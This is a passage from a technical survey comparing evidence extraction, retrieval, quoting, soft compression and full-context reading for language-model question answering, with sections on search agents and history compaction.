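Full-context reading beat the better retrieval method with all five readers, by 0.05 to 0.13. GPT-5's lead amounts to only two of the 38 questions, and the agreement between readers is weaker evidence than it looks because they all answered the same questions. A larger run with three open models on 200 questions also favored full-context reading, by 0.07 to 0.24. The limit of three paragraphs is also very tight.

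The mechanism is convincing, though. A paragraph about a paper's results seldom names its author, so extracting it alone breaks its link to the question. Restoring titles and headings raised the scores of four readers by 0.04 to 0.09. When the right paragraph was missing, the readers often declined to answer. They refused 24% to 40% of the answerable questions with retrieval and 13% to 18% with the full pool. The test also includes 12 unanswerable questions, for which a refusal is correct, so a system that loses evidence gets credit there, and the two methods look tied across all 50 questions.

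### A trained reader against retrieval on long documents

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, improved the reader and left the document whole. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to quote from the document while it reasons, and rewarded each quotation by

$$r = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

Here $L(s)$ is how badly a separate frozen model predicts the quoted text $s$ without context, and $L(s \mid x, c)$ is how badly it does so given the question $x$ and the document $c$. A stock phrase scores low because it is easy to predict either way, while a specific name or date scores almost 1 because it is hard to guess without the document.

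The comparison of LongR with retrieval used LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. The agentic systems in the table, R-Search and AutoRefine, are different 7-billion-parameter models that issue several searches of their own.

| System | All questions | Under 32K tokens | 32K to 128K | Over 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, full document | 33.0 | 36.2 | 29.4 | 35.0 |
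| Qwen3-8B, retrieved chunks | 34.6 | 38.5 | 28.8 | 39.8 |
| LongR, full document | 36.2 | 38.8 | 32.7 | 39.1 |
| R-Search-7B | 28.4 | 28.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| AutoRefine-7B | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.1 | 30.6 |

LongR had the best overall score, but it differs from the retrieval baseline in both training and input, and no experiment gave the trained reader retrieved chunks. The first two rows compare methods using the same reader, and there simple retrieval led by 1.6 points. This lead is small, since LongR's score had a standard deviation of 1.0 across random seeds. All these scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

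Retrieval led by 4.9 points on documents of more than 128,000 tokens, where it also slightly outscored LongR. Such documents are near or over Qwen3-8B's limit of roughly 131,000 tokens, so the full-document reader probably received a truncated copy, while the search could reach every part. Retrieval had no advantage in the middle range, where documents are long but still fit.

*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) comes closest in design to a test of growing noise. It compares full context, retrieval and a hybrid of the two while varying the number of documents from 5 to 100 and the share of noise from 0 to 75%. The reader is K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a million-token window. On NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, word-overlap F1 averaged 0.048 for full context, 0.035 for retrieval and 0.050 for the hybrid. Exact match was zero in every condition because the model writes long,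 step-by-step answers that never match the short reference. With scores this low, the differences may reflect phrasing more than which method found the answer.

The study's other two question sets also show little clear difference between the methods. On HotpotQA, retrieval produced unsupported answers slightly less often than full context (10.3% against 12.3%), with similar F1. On MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations grounded in several documents, the rate of unsupported answers was 20% to 33% for every method and did not rise steadily with noise.

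### Searching a collection too large to read

Banerjee and colleagues' second comparison uses 609 news articles, totaling about 1.2 million tokens, and questions that need two to four facts from different articles. An embedding search over chunks of 256 tokens returned at least one needed fact among its top ten results for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%.

Mediocre recall can produce a large gap between finding some of the evidence and finding all of it. If a search finds each of three needed facts 44% of the time, independently, it finds at least one for 82% of questions but all three for only 9%. A benchmark that counts a question as covered when any relevant chunk is retrieved will therefore greatly overstate the search's performance on such questions.

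On a sample of 50 of these questions, the answers were much worse with retrieval.

| Reader | Top ten chunks from 609 articles | Every needed article plus 20 others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The full-context readers got about 63,000 tokens, including every needed article and 20 random articles as noise. The whole collection would have overflowed a million-token window. The right-hand column therefore assumes perfect article selection. Retrieval, by contrast, returned the chunks most similar to the question, which are more distracting than random articles. Banerjee and colleagues point out that the two conditions are not matched and present the gap as the performance lost by searching. Even with 200 chunks, about as much text as the full-context readers received, all three readers did worse with retrieval.

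In their other test, which hides a fact in a book and asks about it indirectly, the search got no better as the text grew longer. One text contains the sentence "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years", and the question is which character cannot eat Brandade, a dish made with fish. The sentence and the question share no distinctive words. To be sure of including the evidence for such questions, the search had to return about 1,900 characters from a 10,000-character text and more than 202,000 from a million-character text, about a fifth of the text each time. The number of distractors ranked above the evidence grew in proportion to the length, as the calculation with overlapping scores predicted for any selector that separates evidence from noise equally well at every length.

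Length reduced the accuracy of strong models much less when the rest of the text was unrelated. When two linked facts were hidden among unrelated single-sentence facts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

When a collection is much larger than the context window, even full-context reading requires selecting text first. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EverMemBench-S on 326 million tokens of text, with distractors that closely resemble the evidence. They could test full-context reading only up to a million tokens, which is 0.3% of the collection. With that limit, a system must discard more than 99% of the text before it either extracts evidence from the rest or reads it all. A longer window only makes this first selection less strict.

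### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Extraction's largest lead, 14 points, was over a full-context baseline that seems not to use its documents, and its largest deficit, 26 to 34 points, was against one that was given preselected documents. When both methods start from the same text and the baseline is sound, they score within about 2 points of each other, except in the eleven-paper test.

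Full-context scores also depend a lot on the prompt. When Banerjee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet and Gemini models to cite the lines they relied on, accuracy rose by 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. That is several times TreeFuse's advantage. If a study compares extraction with a plain full-context prompt, the difference it finds may come from the lack of such an instruction.

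Extraction works well on questions with scattered evidence in some studies and poorly in others. TreeFuse gained most on the multi-hop sets, and EviOmni beat the full passages only on HotpotQA, while embedding search failed on questions that needed several facts. The results probably differ because the selectors process different amounts of text together. TreeFuse's model has read the whole document and EviOmni reads its five passages together, so both can detect that the London sentence makes the Thames sentence relevant. An embedding search compares each chunk only with the question. TreeFuse lost its advantage when the researchers removed the tree and kept the same sections. Qwen3.8-Max's average on the two multi-hop sets fell from 81.1 to 77.5, below the 79.9 it got from full documents. With fixed chunks of 200 tokens, it fell to 76.1.

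The size of the selection matters for the same questions. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani, in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA*, argue that a fixed budget either wastes tokens or omits evidence, and that questions which combine facts from many passages have no single best context size. Their method sets a threshold on the similarity scores, so the number of passages varies with the question. The eleven-paper test instead used a fixed budget of three paragraphs. Size also mattered for Dasgupta and colleagues' selector, which did much better than whole passages at 128 tokens but no better at 2,048.

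Extraction can help stronger readers less, as the break-even formula implies. In the Ext2Gen test, noise lowered the 3-billion-parameter reader's score on the judge's measure by 28 points and the 8-billion-parameter reader's by 18.5. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* also lists distraction under limited model capacity as a drawback of full-document input. Among TreeFuse's four readers, Kimi-K2.6 had by far the lowest full-document average, 52.4, and gained 3.8 points. The other three gained 1.0 on average, with no clear relation between gain and strength. Kimi's low scores may partly reflect wordy answers, which word-overlap F1 penalises, so its gain is uncertain too.

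The effect of distractor type is harder to isolate because few of these studies vary it. Ext2Gen's chunks were retrieved for the same question and badly hurt small readers. The unrelated facts in Banerjee and colleagues' test barely hurt GPT-5, so a selector would help little there.

Every comparison that starts from the same text uses a modest amount of it, whether five passages, about 26 chunks, eleven papers or a single document. Gao and colleagues found that related passages reduced a reader's accuracy far more at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. A selector with high recall could have a clear advantage at the greater length, but none of these studies tests one there. The longest documents in LongBench v2 come closest to such a test, but they exceed the reader's context window.

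The table sorts the studies by these factors. The result is the extraction score minus the full-context score in percentage points, so a positive number means extraction scored higher.

| Study | Selector chose from | Competing text | Evidence | Reader | Result | Weak point of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Retrieved documents | Search results | Single and scattered | Qwen2.5-7B | +13.9 | Very low full-document scores |
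| EviOmni, Natural Questions and TriviaQA | 5 retrieved passages | Search results | Mostly single | Qwen2.5, 7B | −1.8 and −0.6 | Few passages |
| EviOmni, HotpotQA | 5 retrieved passages | Search results | Scattered | Qwen2.5, 7B | +2.2 | Extractor may do some of the reasoning |
| Song and colleagues | Up to 26 chunks | Related | Single | Llama-3.1-8B | +18.5 | Assumes a perfect selector |
| Xu and colleagues | One full input | Rest of the input | Mostly scattered | Four large 2026 models | +1.7 | Another model reads everything first |
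| Banerjee and colleagues, research papers | 11 papers | Papers from the same field | One paper, named indirectly | Five models, including GPT-5.5 | −5 to −13 | 38 questions, three paragraphs |
| Banerjee and colleagues, news | 609 articles | Similar chunks, against random articles for full context | 2 to 4 articles | GPT-5, Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | −26 to −34 | Full-context readers got the right articles |
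| Yu and colleagues, all lengths | One document | Rest of the document | Varies | Qwen3-8B | +1.6 | Scores near guessing |
| Yu and colleagues, over 128K tokens | One document | Rest of the document | Varies | Qwen3-8B | +4.9 | Documents exceed the window |
| *When Context Overwhelms*, NarrativeQA | 5 to 100 documents | 0 to 75% noise | Spread through a story | K2-Think-v2 | −1.3 | Scores near zero |
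| Lin and colleagues | 326 million tokens | Close resemblances | Varies | Windows up to 1 million tokens | No full-context score possible | Text exceeds any window |

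## Marking the evidence without deleting the rest

Hard extraction directs the model to the evidence and also removes everything else, so a comparison with full-context reading cannot show which effect produces a gain. Several newer methods separate the two by quoting or emphasising the evidence while keeping the passages in the input. Others replace the passages with vectors and give more space to the relevant ones. If marking alone recovers the lost accuracy, a system can avoid the risk of deleting a sentence it needs later.

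### Quoting the evidence beside the question

*ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) selects evidence using the reader's own attention, with no training. The reader processes the whole prompt, and the method records how much the last eight tokens attend to each context token, averaged over a chosen set of heads. It copies the sentences containing the highest-scoring tokens and inserts the copies between the context and the question. Then it repeats the selection with the copies in place. After two rounds, the reader answers from the full context plus the copies, which add fewer than 128 tokens.

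The second round suits questions that need a chain of facts, like the river question. Once the London sentence is copied next to the question, the model can match the Thames sentence to it. In a test on three question sets, a second round raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.22. Further rounds helped on some sets but not on others.

The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over eight question sets at 128,000 tokens, calculated from the scores for each set.

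| Method | What the reader receives | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reading | Full text | 13.3 | 28.8 | 30.6 |
| ReContext | Full text plus copied sentences | 22.4 | 33.3 | 34.9 |
| DAC | Compressed text | 13.8 | 28.4 | 25.1 |
| A-MEM | Notes retrieved from a memory store | 16.9 | 27.1 | 30.5 |
| AttnSharp | Full text, sharpened attention | 13.3 | 26.6 | 29.5 |
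| DySCO | Full text, rescaled attention | 15.1 | 29.9 | 29.4 |

ReContext gained 4 to 9 points over plain reading, while DAC and A-MEM, which shorten the text, mostly gained nothing. That comparison is unfair to extraction, because DAC compresses without regard to the question and A-MEM finds its evidence in a different way. No experiment had the reader model answer from ReContext's copied sentences alone. The 9-point gain comes from a model that got almost nothing right on five of the eight test sets, so the 4-point gains on the other two models are a better guide.

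Zhao and colleagues prove that each round moves the model's internal state closer to the answer. The proof assumes that the answer token already has the highest attention score, so every round adds another copy of it. If a distractor had the highest score, the same argument implies that each round would add another copy of the distractor.

### Training a model to quote

*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EAPO, a method that trains the reader model itself to analyse the question, copy out relevant passages word for word, reason from those quotes and then answer. The full text stays in the prompt. During reinforcement learning, a judge model compares the quotes from six attempts at the same question and scores each from 1 to 5. The reward is weighted 60% on the answer, 30% on the quotes and 10%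 on the format.

The control is the same model trained on format and answers but not rewarded for its quotes. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight long-context tests of up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | Untrained | Trained without the quote reward | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.2 | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 48.1 | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.0 | 59.2 | 63.1 |

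Rewarding the quotes therefore adds 1.2 to 3.9 points beyond ordinary training, but giving them too much weight lowers performance. When Guan and colleagues raised the quotes' share of the reward from 30% to 50%, the Thinking model's average fell back to 59.2.

Another experiment measured how much the model would gain from better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the correct answers, extracted the evidence for questions from MuSiQue. The untrained Instruct model scored 63.0% with that evidence and 45.0% with the original documents. After EAPO training, it scored 59.5% with the full text in place, a gain of 14.5 points compared with the 18 from Gemini's evidence. The training data included other MuSiQue questions, which probably accounts for some of the gain from training.

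Quoted evidence can be fragments that the model still has to connect. In Xia, Xie and colleagues' *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026), the model quotes evidence with the identifier of its source block, writes a short summary connecting the quotes, and then answers. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 32.6 on seven long-context benchmarks, compared with 19.1 for the model it started from. The 7-billion-parameter version averaged 28.6, compared with 9.6 for its starting model.

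Some of that gain has little to do with evidence. Two of the test benchmarks, MRCR and Frames, were also among the largest sources of training data, and the researchers' software gave zero to any answer it could not parse. The lead over larger models depends on a limit of 4,000 output tokens. Under that limit, Qwen3.8-27B finished only 41% of its answers and scored 22.4. With 16,000 tokens it scored 43.7, above the trained 14-billion-parameter model's 33.6.

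Xia and colleagues then hid parts of the model's output from later steps while keeping the document visible. Hiding the quotes lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 4.3 points, hiding the summary lowered it by 8.5, and hiding both lowered it by 10.3, so the summary evidently helps more than the quotes. But the model had learned to answer from its own notes, so these losses may overstate how poorly it would read a document if it had never learned to take notes.

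### Deleting the document once a summary exists

One experiment by Xia and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of deletion. The documents averaged about 15,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each document and its question, without the correct answer, and wrote a summary of about 460 tokens. Another model then answered the question from the document, the summary or both. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over three ranges of document length.

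| Input | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Document | 89.0 | 72.6 |
| Summary | 97.4 | 93.0 |
| Document and summary | 94.5 | 96.7 |

Keeping the document alongside the summary seems to hurt the stronger reader, Opus, and help the weaker one, Qwen, but each effect amounts to only a few questions. The percentages are consistent with a set of 200 questions, only 23 of them about documents longer than 40,000 tokens. Assuming 200 questions, Opus answered 196 correctly from the summary alone and 194 from the summary and document together, while Qwen answered 190 and 194. Qwen answered 150 correctly from the document alone.

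Qwen answered 40 more questions correctly with the summary, and 4 fewer when the document was then deleted. For this model, nearly all the benefit came from finding and organising the evidence. The result is limited because a strong model wrote the summaries and may have put the answers in them, and because 15,000 tokens is short enough that the rest of the text does little harm.

The quality of the marking matters far more than whether the rest is deleted. When Qwen wrote its own summaries and kept the document, its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 69.3% with a 140-token summary, but rose to 77.8% with 600 tokens and 85.9% with 1,040.

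### Reasoning models that need no marking

A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers, may pick out the evidence without being prompted to. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that such models score as well on long, noisy contexts as models given only the evidence. If that holds widely, neither extraction nor quoting would improve reasoning models' scores.

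The theorem by Bansal and colleagues on what generated tokens can pick up doesn't rule out this result. It limits only tokens that attend weakly to the evidence, and each reasoning step brings new queries that may match the evidence better. The gain probably comes more from those queries than from having the evidence in the prompt twice. Under softmax, a head that gives the evidence 10% of its attention would give two equally good copies only 18% combined.

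Two results from the quoting studies partly support the claim. On MuSiQue, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking scored 60.0% from the full documents, only 3 points below its non-reasoning sibling's score with evidence supplied by Gemini. The comparison is between two different models, and the Thinking model might score higher with supplied evidence.

Reasoning helps smaller models but doesn't close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues turned on Qwen3-4B's reasoning mode at 128,000 tokens, scores for plain reading rose from 2% to 8% on Natural Questions, from 0% to 14% on PopQA and from 51% to 69% on a multiple-choice set. Adding ReContext raised them further, to 15%, 18% and 72%. A model this weak at this length has presumably missed most of the evidence, with or without a chain of thought, and the theorem covers that case.

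### Changing how much each token counts

Other methods change the attention weights inside the model. AttnSharp and DySCO strengthen attention to tokens that look relevant. In the ReContext comparison, neither beat plain reading by more than 2 points on any of the three models, and sharpening lowered two of the three averages. Lowering the softmax temperature also failed in experiments by Gao and colleagues.

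Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Making RALM Robust to Irrelevant Contexts via Layer Knowledge Guided Attention*, work with whole passages. Their method uses knowledge in the model's different layers to estimate each passage's relevance and assign a confidence to that estimate, then steers attention towards the passages that score well. They report better results than existing methods on retrieval benchmarks. If the method wrongly gives a passage a low score, the passage still stays in the input.

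Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *ReFilter*, go further and keep the retrieved text out of the prompt altogether. A separate encoder turns every passage token into a vector $c_j$. A gate then compares each vector with the reader's current state $h$ and decides how much of it to add:

$$w_j = \mu_j\,\sigma\!\left(W \cdot [c_j; h] + b\right), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\text{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j c_j\Big)$$

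The function $\sigma$ keeps the gate's output between 0 and 1. The number $\mu_j$ is a learned weight for the token's position in the list of passages, $W$ and $b$ are the gate's learned parameters, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. Unlike softmax weights, the gate values do not have to add up to one, so weight on a distractor does not directly reduce the weight on the evidence. But the gate never reaches exactly zero, and LayerNorm then rescales the sum to a standard size, so many small contributions from noise can still drown out the evidence.

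The table gives word-overlap F1 (%) averaged over four question sets, with three passages of up to 256 tokens each.

| Reader | No passages | Passages in the prompt | ReFilter, trained on the same question sets | ReFilter, trained on general data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 20.9 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.0 | 30.3 | 36.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.3 | 18.7 | 25.2 | 21.4 |
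| Qwen2.5-14B | 33.3 | 34.3 | 37.1 | 34.2 |

The reader with passages in its prompt got no training, so the fairer comparison is with the last column. Against that column, ReFilter leads by about 3 points for two readers and ties for the other two. An ablation on Qwen2.5-1.5B supports the finer filtering, since a gate that scored whole chunks instead of tokens scored 1.1 points lower on average. On HotpotQA, though, the full method scored below all three of its cut-down versions.

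Chen and colleagues also replaced 33% or 66% of the retrieved text with random passages from medical Wikipedia, and ReFilter's scores dropped least. This is weak evidence that ReFilter resists distractors, because random medical text is close to neutral filler for general questions, and replacing passages at random can remove the evidence as well as add noise. Putting the retrieved passages in the prompt also improved these readers' accuracy by only 0.4 to 5 points, so there was little gain to lose.

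### Compressing passages into vectors

Soft compression replaces each passage with a short series of learned vectors that the reader processes like tokens. The simplest version gives every passage the same number. Sakhno, Davydenko and colleagues (2026), in *AdaMem*, divide a fixed budget of $B$ vectors by relevance instead. A small model reads the question with one passage at a time and gives the passage a score. The method standardises the scores within the retrieved set, giving $\hat{s}_i$, and allots passage $i$ a share of

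$$a_i = B \cdot \frac{e^{\hat{s}_i/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\hat{s}_k/\tau}}$$

It then rounds the shares to whole numbers and drops any passage that ends up with none. With 24 vectors and $\tau = 1$, the rule uses the invented scores for the Olympics passages (2.5, 3 and 1) to give the London sentence 8 vectors, the Thames sentence 15 and the Seine passage 1. At $\tau = 0.5$ the split is 6, 18 and 0, so the Seine passage is dropped.

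Lowering the temperature $\tau$ thus moves the rule from equal treatment of all passages toward outright selection. On TriviaQA, the best $\tau$ fell from 1.0 to 0.5 as the number of vectors dropped from a sixteenth to a sixty-fourth of the original token count, so the best rule came closer to hard extraction as the budget tightened.

Sakhno and colleagues tested 25 retrieved passages with Mistral-7B as the reader. Across six question sets, full-context reading averaged 61.1%, while AdaMem averaged 59.0% at sixteenfold compression and 57.4% at sixty-fourfold. Equal shares averaged only 50.4% at sixty-fourfold. AdaMem beat the full text only on PopQA, by 1.4 points. Its largest loss, 5.2 points, was on HotpotQA, probably because it scores each passage separately.

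Guo, Zhang and Ren (2026) report in *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* that a model can answer questions better from compressed passages than from the full text. Their method, DEX-Comp, compresses each document once, before any question arrives, to a sixteenth of its length. Compression models usually learn by imitating a reader that sees the full text, so they also learn its mistakes. DEX-Comp imitates that reader only on questions it answers correctly. It then uses reinforcement learning on the questions the reader failed, with a reward for any answer that contains the correct one.

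The table gives accuracy (%) as judged by Gemini 3 Flash, averaged over five question sets, with Mistral-7B as the reader.

| Input | 5 passages | 15 passages | 30 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, no further training | 70.5 | 70.5 | 69.5 |
| Vectors, ordinary imitation (PISCO) | 67.7 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| Vectors, DEX-Comp | 72.5 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Full text, same reinforcement learning | 76.8 | not reported | did not fit in memory |

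Reinforcement learning raised the compressed reader from 67.9% to 72.5% at five passages, but the last row shows that it also raised the full-text reader from 70.5% to 76.8%. The compressed reader's gain over the original text therefore came from the training, and compression lowered the score by about 4 points. Compression also had little noise to remove for this reader, since it lost only 1 point between 5 and 30 passages.

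Compression's advantage is that it saves time and compute. With 30 passages and batches of eight questions, DEX-Comp cut the wait for the first token of an answer from 4.8 seconds to 0.2. Training it with five passages took 13 GPU-hours, compared with 38 for the full-text version.

Compressed vectors can also distract the model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Soft Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained an encoder to pack whole documents into vectors from which a frozen model could rebuild the text. When they told that model to ignore the document and print a random string, it reproduced the document anyway, with its attention concentrated on the vectors. It followed the instruction when the prompt contained the ordinary text instead. They recommend compressing only the information the question calls for, but a compressor that does this has to select evidence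 and can make the same errors as other selection methods.

### What a selection error costs

When a method keeps the full text, the model reading it can in principle recover from a bad quote, but Guan and colleagues found that it seldom does. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct produce several chains of reasoning from the same quotes, and for 96.5% of questions the chains were essentially identical. Choosing the best chain did not raise accuracy, but choosing the best of several sets of quotes did. They prompted the model to connect the quotes to the answer, which may have discouraged it from looking elsewhere. ReContext does not give its copied sentences this role, so the model may find it easier to ignore a wrong one.

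Xia and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. Their 14-billion-parameter model had to choose which statement about the novel *The Vegetarian* a 31,000-token text supports. It found a relevant block but attributed to the International Booker Prize judges an opinion that the block does not contain. The model then included this invented claim in its summary, which led it to the wrong option. The model it was trained from chose correctly.

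AdaMem loses a passage entirely when it assigns it no vectors, just as a hard selector does when it deletes one, and a low-scoring passage that keeps one or two vectors may still lose the detail that mattered. AdaMem's compressor also cuts every input, including the question, to 128 tokens, so evidence near the end of a long passage can be lost before scoring. DEX-Comp drops no passage, but it must select what to preserve before the question is available. When a ReFilter gate closes on the wrong token, only a faint trace of that token remains in a single sum. With all three methods, the reader can't go back to the original text. The same is true of Du and colleagues' recitation method once it has moved the copied text to a fresh prompt.

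## What agents and running systems show about trimming

The comparisons so far gave a model one question and a fixed set of passages. An agent runs its own searches one after another, and each result stays in its context while it decides what to look for next. At every step the model takes in the whole history again. If each of $n$ steps adds $s$ tokens, the total input is

$$s + 2s + \dots + ns = \frac{s\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

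An agent that rereads its earlier results at every step has a reason to trim them even when they all fit in its window. If each step adds 3,000 tokens, the context holds only 60,000 tokens after 20 steps, but the total input comes to 630,000. Keeping only the five latest results would cut that total to 270,000. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) measured a search agent on ViDoRe v3, a document retrieval benchmark, and found that it averaged 764,100 input tokens and 107 seconds per query, while a standard search took 0.67 seconds.

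### Searching again after a missed passage

An agent that notices a gap in its evidence can search again, which makes some selection errors less harmful. RAGFlow, the team behind the retrieval system of that name, argues that a simple search command seems to meet most of an agent's needs, though it requires a lot of data engineering. A developer might also prepare compact records in advance that pair each claim with its evidence, so the agent can check them before reading longer passages. Suppose these records cut query tokens by 90% when they are enough to answer the question and add 2% when they aren't.

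If all questions took about the same compute to answer without the records, the records would save as much compute as they use at query time once they sufficed for about 2% of questions. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to build the records and assumes that the agent can tell when a record is insufficient. A record that looks complete but omits a condition could still lead to a wrong answer, as a bad selector could.

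The search method still matters. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) tested keyword and embedding search in the same agent loop on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 hard research questions. The agent scored 30.5 with keyword search and 48.2 with embedding search. On four multi-hop question sets, the gap was only 0.8 to 6.6 points. Collection size matters too. *BM25 Wins at Scale* varied it about 450-fold while keeping the questions and relevant documents fixed. An agent that browses files did best on small collections, and keyword search did best on large ones.

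Keeping a running record of the evidence can also increase the number of tokens an agent reads. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026), an agent that kept one read 7,161 retrieved tokens per question on MuSiQue, compared with 5,015 for a similar agent that didn't. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where the record improved accuracy most, the two agents read about the same amount. On MuSiQue, a smaller share of the remaining failures came from passages the agent never found, and a larger share from faulty reasoning after it had found them.

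A good search loop may leave little accuracy for extraction to add. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reached 92% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial filings, while a model given exactly the right evidence reached 94%. A perfect selector could have added about 2 points. The agent used 114,800 tokens per question, 7.8 times as many as a single search, so a selector could have helped far more by reducing tokens than by improving accuracy.

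### Removing text or telling the model to ignore it

An agent's context also contains its own earlier output, which can be wrong. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compared two ways of handling such errors. In the test conversations, the user reveals a single question in pieces over several messages, and the assistant often guesses too early and sticks to its guess. Before the final answer, a separate model, the analyser, writes down what the user wants.

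In one version, the analyser receives only the system message and the user's messages. In the other, it receives the whole conversation, with instructions to attribute each requirement to its source and treat the assistant's interpretations as hypotheses. The paper calls these hard and soft attention, though the first is really hard extraction. The table shows the accuracy (%) of the final answer.

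| Task | Context for the final answer | Analyser without assistant turns | Analyser told to discount them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Conversation plus analysis | 80 | 40 |
| Code | Conversation plus analysis | 40 | 13 |
| Database queries | Conversation plus analysis | 54 | 31 |
| Maths | Rebuilt from the analysis | 67 | 42 |
| Code | Rebuilt from the analysis | 46 | 23 |
| Database queries | Rebuilt from the analysis | 54 | 31 |

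Each cell has only about 7 to 13 cases. With ten per cell, 80% against 40% would mean 8 correct answers against 4, and chance would produce a gap like that about one time in six. All six comparisons point the same way, but they are not independent. A related test with 19 to 25 conversations per task gives stronger evidence. Letting the analyser see the assistant's turns lowered accuracy from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database queries. On maths and code, that was worse than using no analyser.

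Shortening the conversation history did not improve accuracy by itself. On all 107 database conversations, gpt-5.4-mini scored 56.1% with the full history and between 47.7% and 53.3% with a faithful summary of it. Rebuilding the prompt around the user's requirements raised accuracy to 75.7%. The faithful summaries kept the assistant's mistakes, much as a selector that separates evidence poorly from distractors keeps the strongest distractors.

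Dropping everything the assistant wrote works only if the user's messages contain all the necessary information. In tau2-bench, where the assistant runs diagnostic tools for a telecom customer, the tool results appear only in the assistant's turns. Three models scored 68% to 79% with the full history and 0% without those turns, because they kept repeating lookups until they ran out of steps. The more selective method, which rebuilds the context only when the analyser finds a problem, scored 58% to 72%, no better than keeping the full history.

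### What agents lose when they shorten their history

When an agent's history approaches the limit of its context window, the software around it usually has a model summarise the work so far and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. Like extraction, it deletes original text, but the summary is newly written and can contain errors that the original did not.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from trimming in *CompAct-Bench*, using 200 tasks: 79 web research questions, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. They kept only tasks that a fixed agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through, had one of twelve models cut the history to a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from the same point.

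The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, with a high of 68.5% using summaries from Claude Opus 5 and a low of 46.0% using those from the worst summariser. Some of the failures may not be due to the summaries, because an agent that succeeds three times in a row can still fail the fourth time. The agent also had only as many steps left as the original run had needed, so a slightly longer route counted as a failure.

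The effect of timing is more informative. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged over the twelve summarisers. In the last column, the agent received no history or summary, only the task and the partly edited code.

| Point of interruption | Research, with summary | Software, with summary | Software, edited code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 |
| 50% | 42.6 | 72.7 | 58.1 |
| 75% | 34.6 | 86.1 | 71.9 |

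A programming agent can reread its progress in the code, but a research agent's findings exist mostly in its context, so a late summary can lose more. The research histories averaged only 8,200 tokens at the first point and 29,300 at the last, which any current model could have read in full. For research tasks, cutting a history that still fits seems to do more harm than good at this level of compression.

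Chen and colleagues also sorted the errors in failed runs. When a summary left out something critical, the agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work, often until it ran out of steps. In another error, which they call premature commitment, the summary presents an open question as settled. For the river question, an agent might note the Thames as a guess to check, and the summary would then give it as the answer. This error appeared in 56.7% of the runs that ended early with a failure and 46.0% of those that ran out of steps. A selector that copies spans word for word cannot rewrite a guess as a fact, but it can delete the sentence marking it as a guess.

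Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found much less damage to task scores. They had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild programs and train small models, and set the context length that triggers a summary at values between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed about the same across this range. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the paper task at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 from 260,000 upwards. These results rest on three papers and two programs, with two runs each. They still fit the software column of the table, because the agents' work was saved on disk.

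The agents mostly lost rules. The program-building task forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting a derived version. On average, the first summary dropped about one of these three rules, and after ten summaries about two were missing. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An extraction step could easily fail the same way. "Do not access the internet" has little in common with a question about a parsing bug, so a selector that scores text by its relevance to the current step would rank the rule low.

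An obvious safeguard when trimming is to keep the original text available. The agents in *Avalon-M1* (2026) replace old tool results with a short marker and later summarise the older history, but can still look up the deleted detail. Salle and colleagues tested a similar arrangement by saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where it was, although an agent has to realise that something is missing before it opens the file. Scores on the paper task barely changed for the two models with million-token windows and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

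### When a selector costs more than it saves

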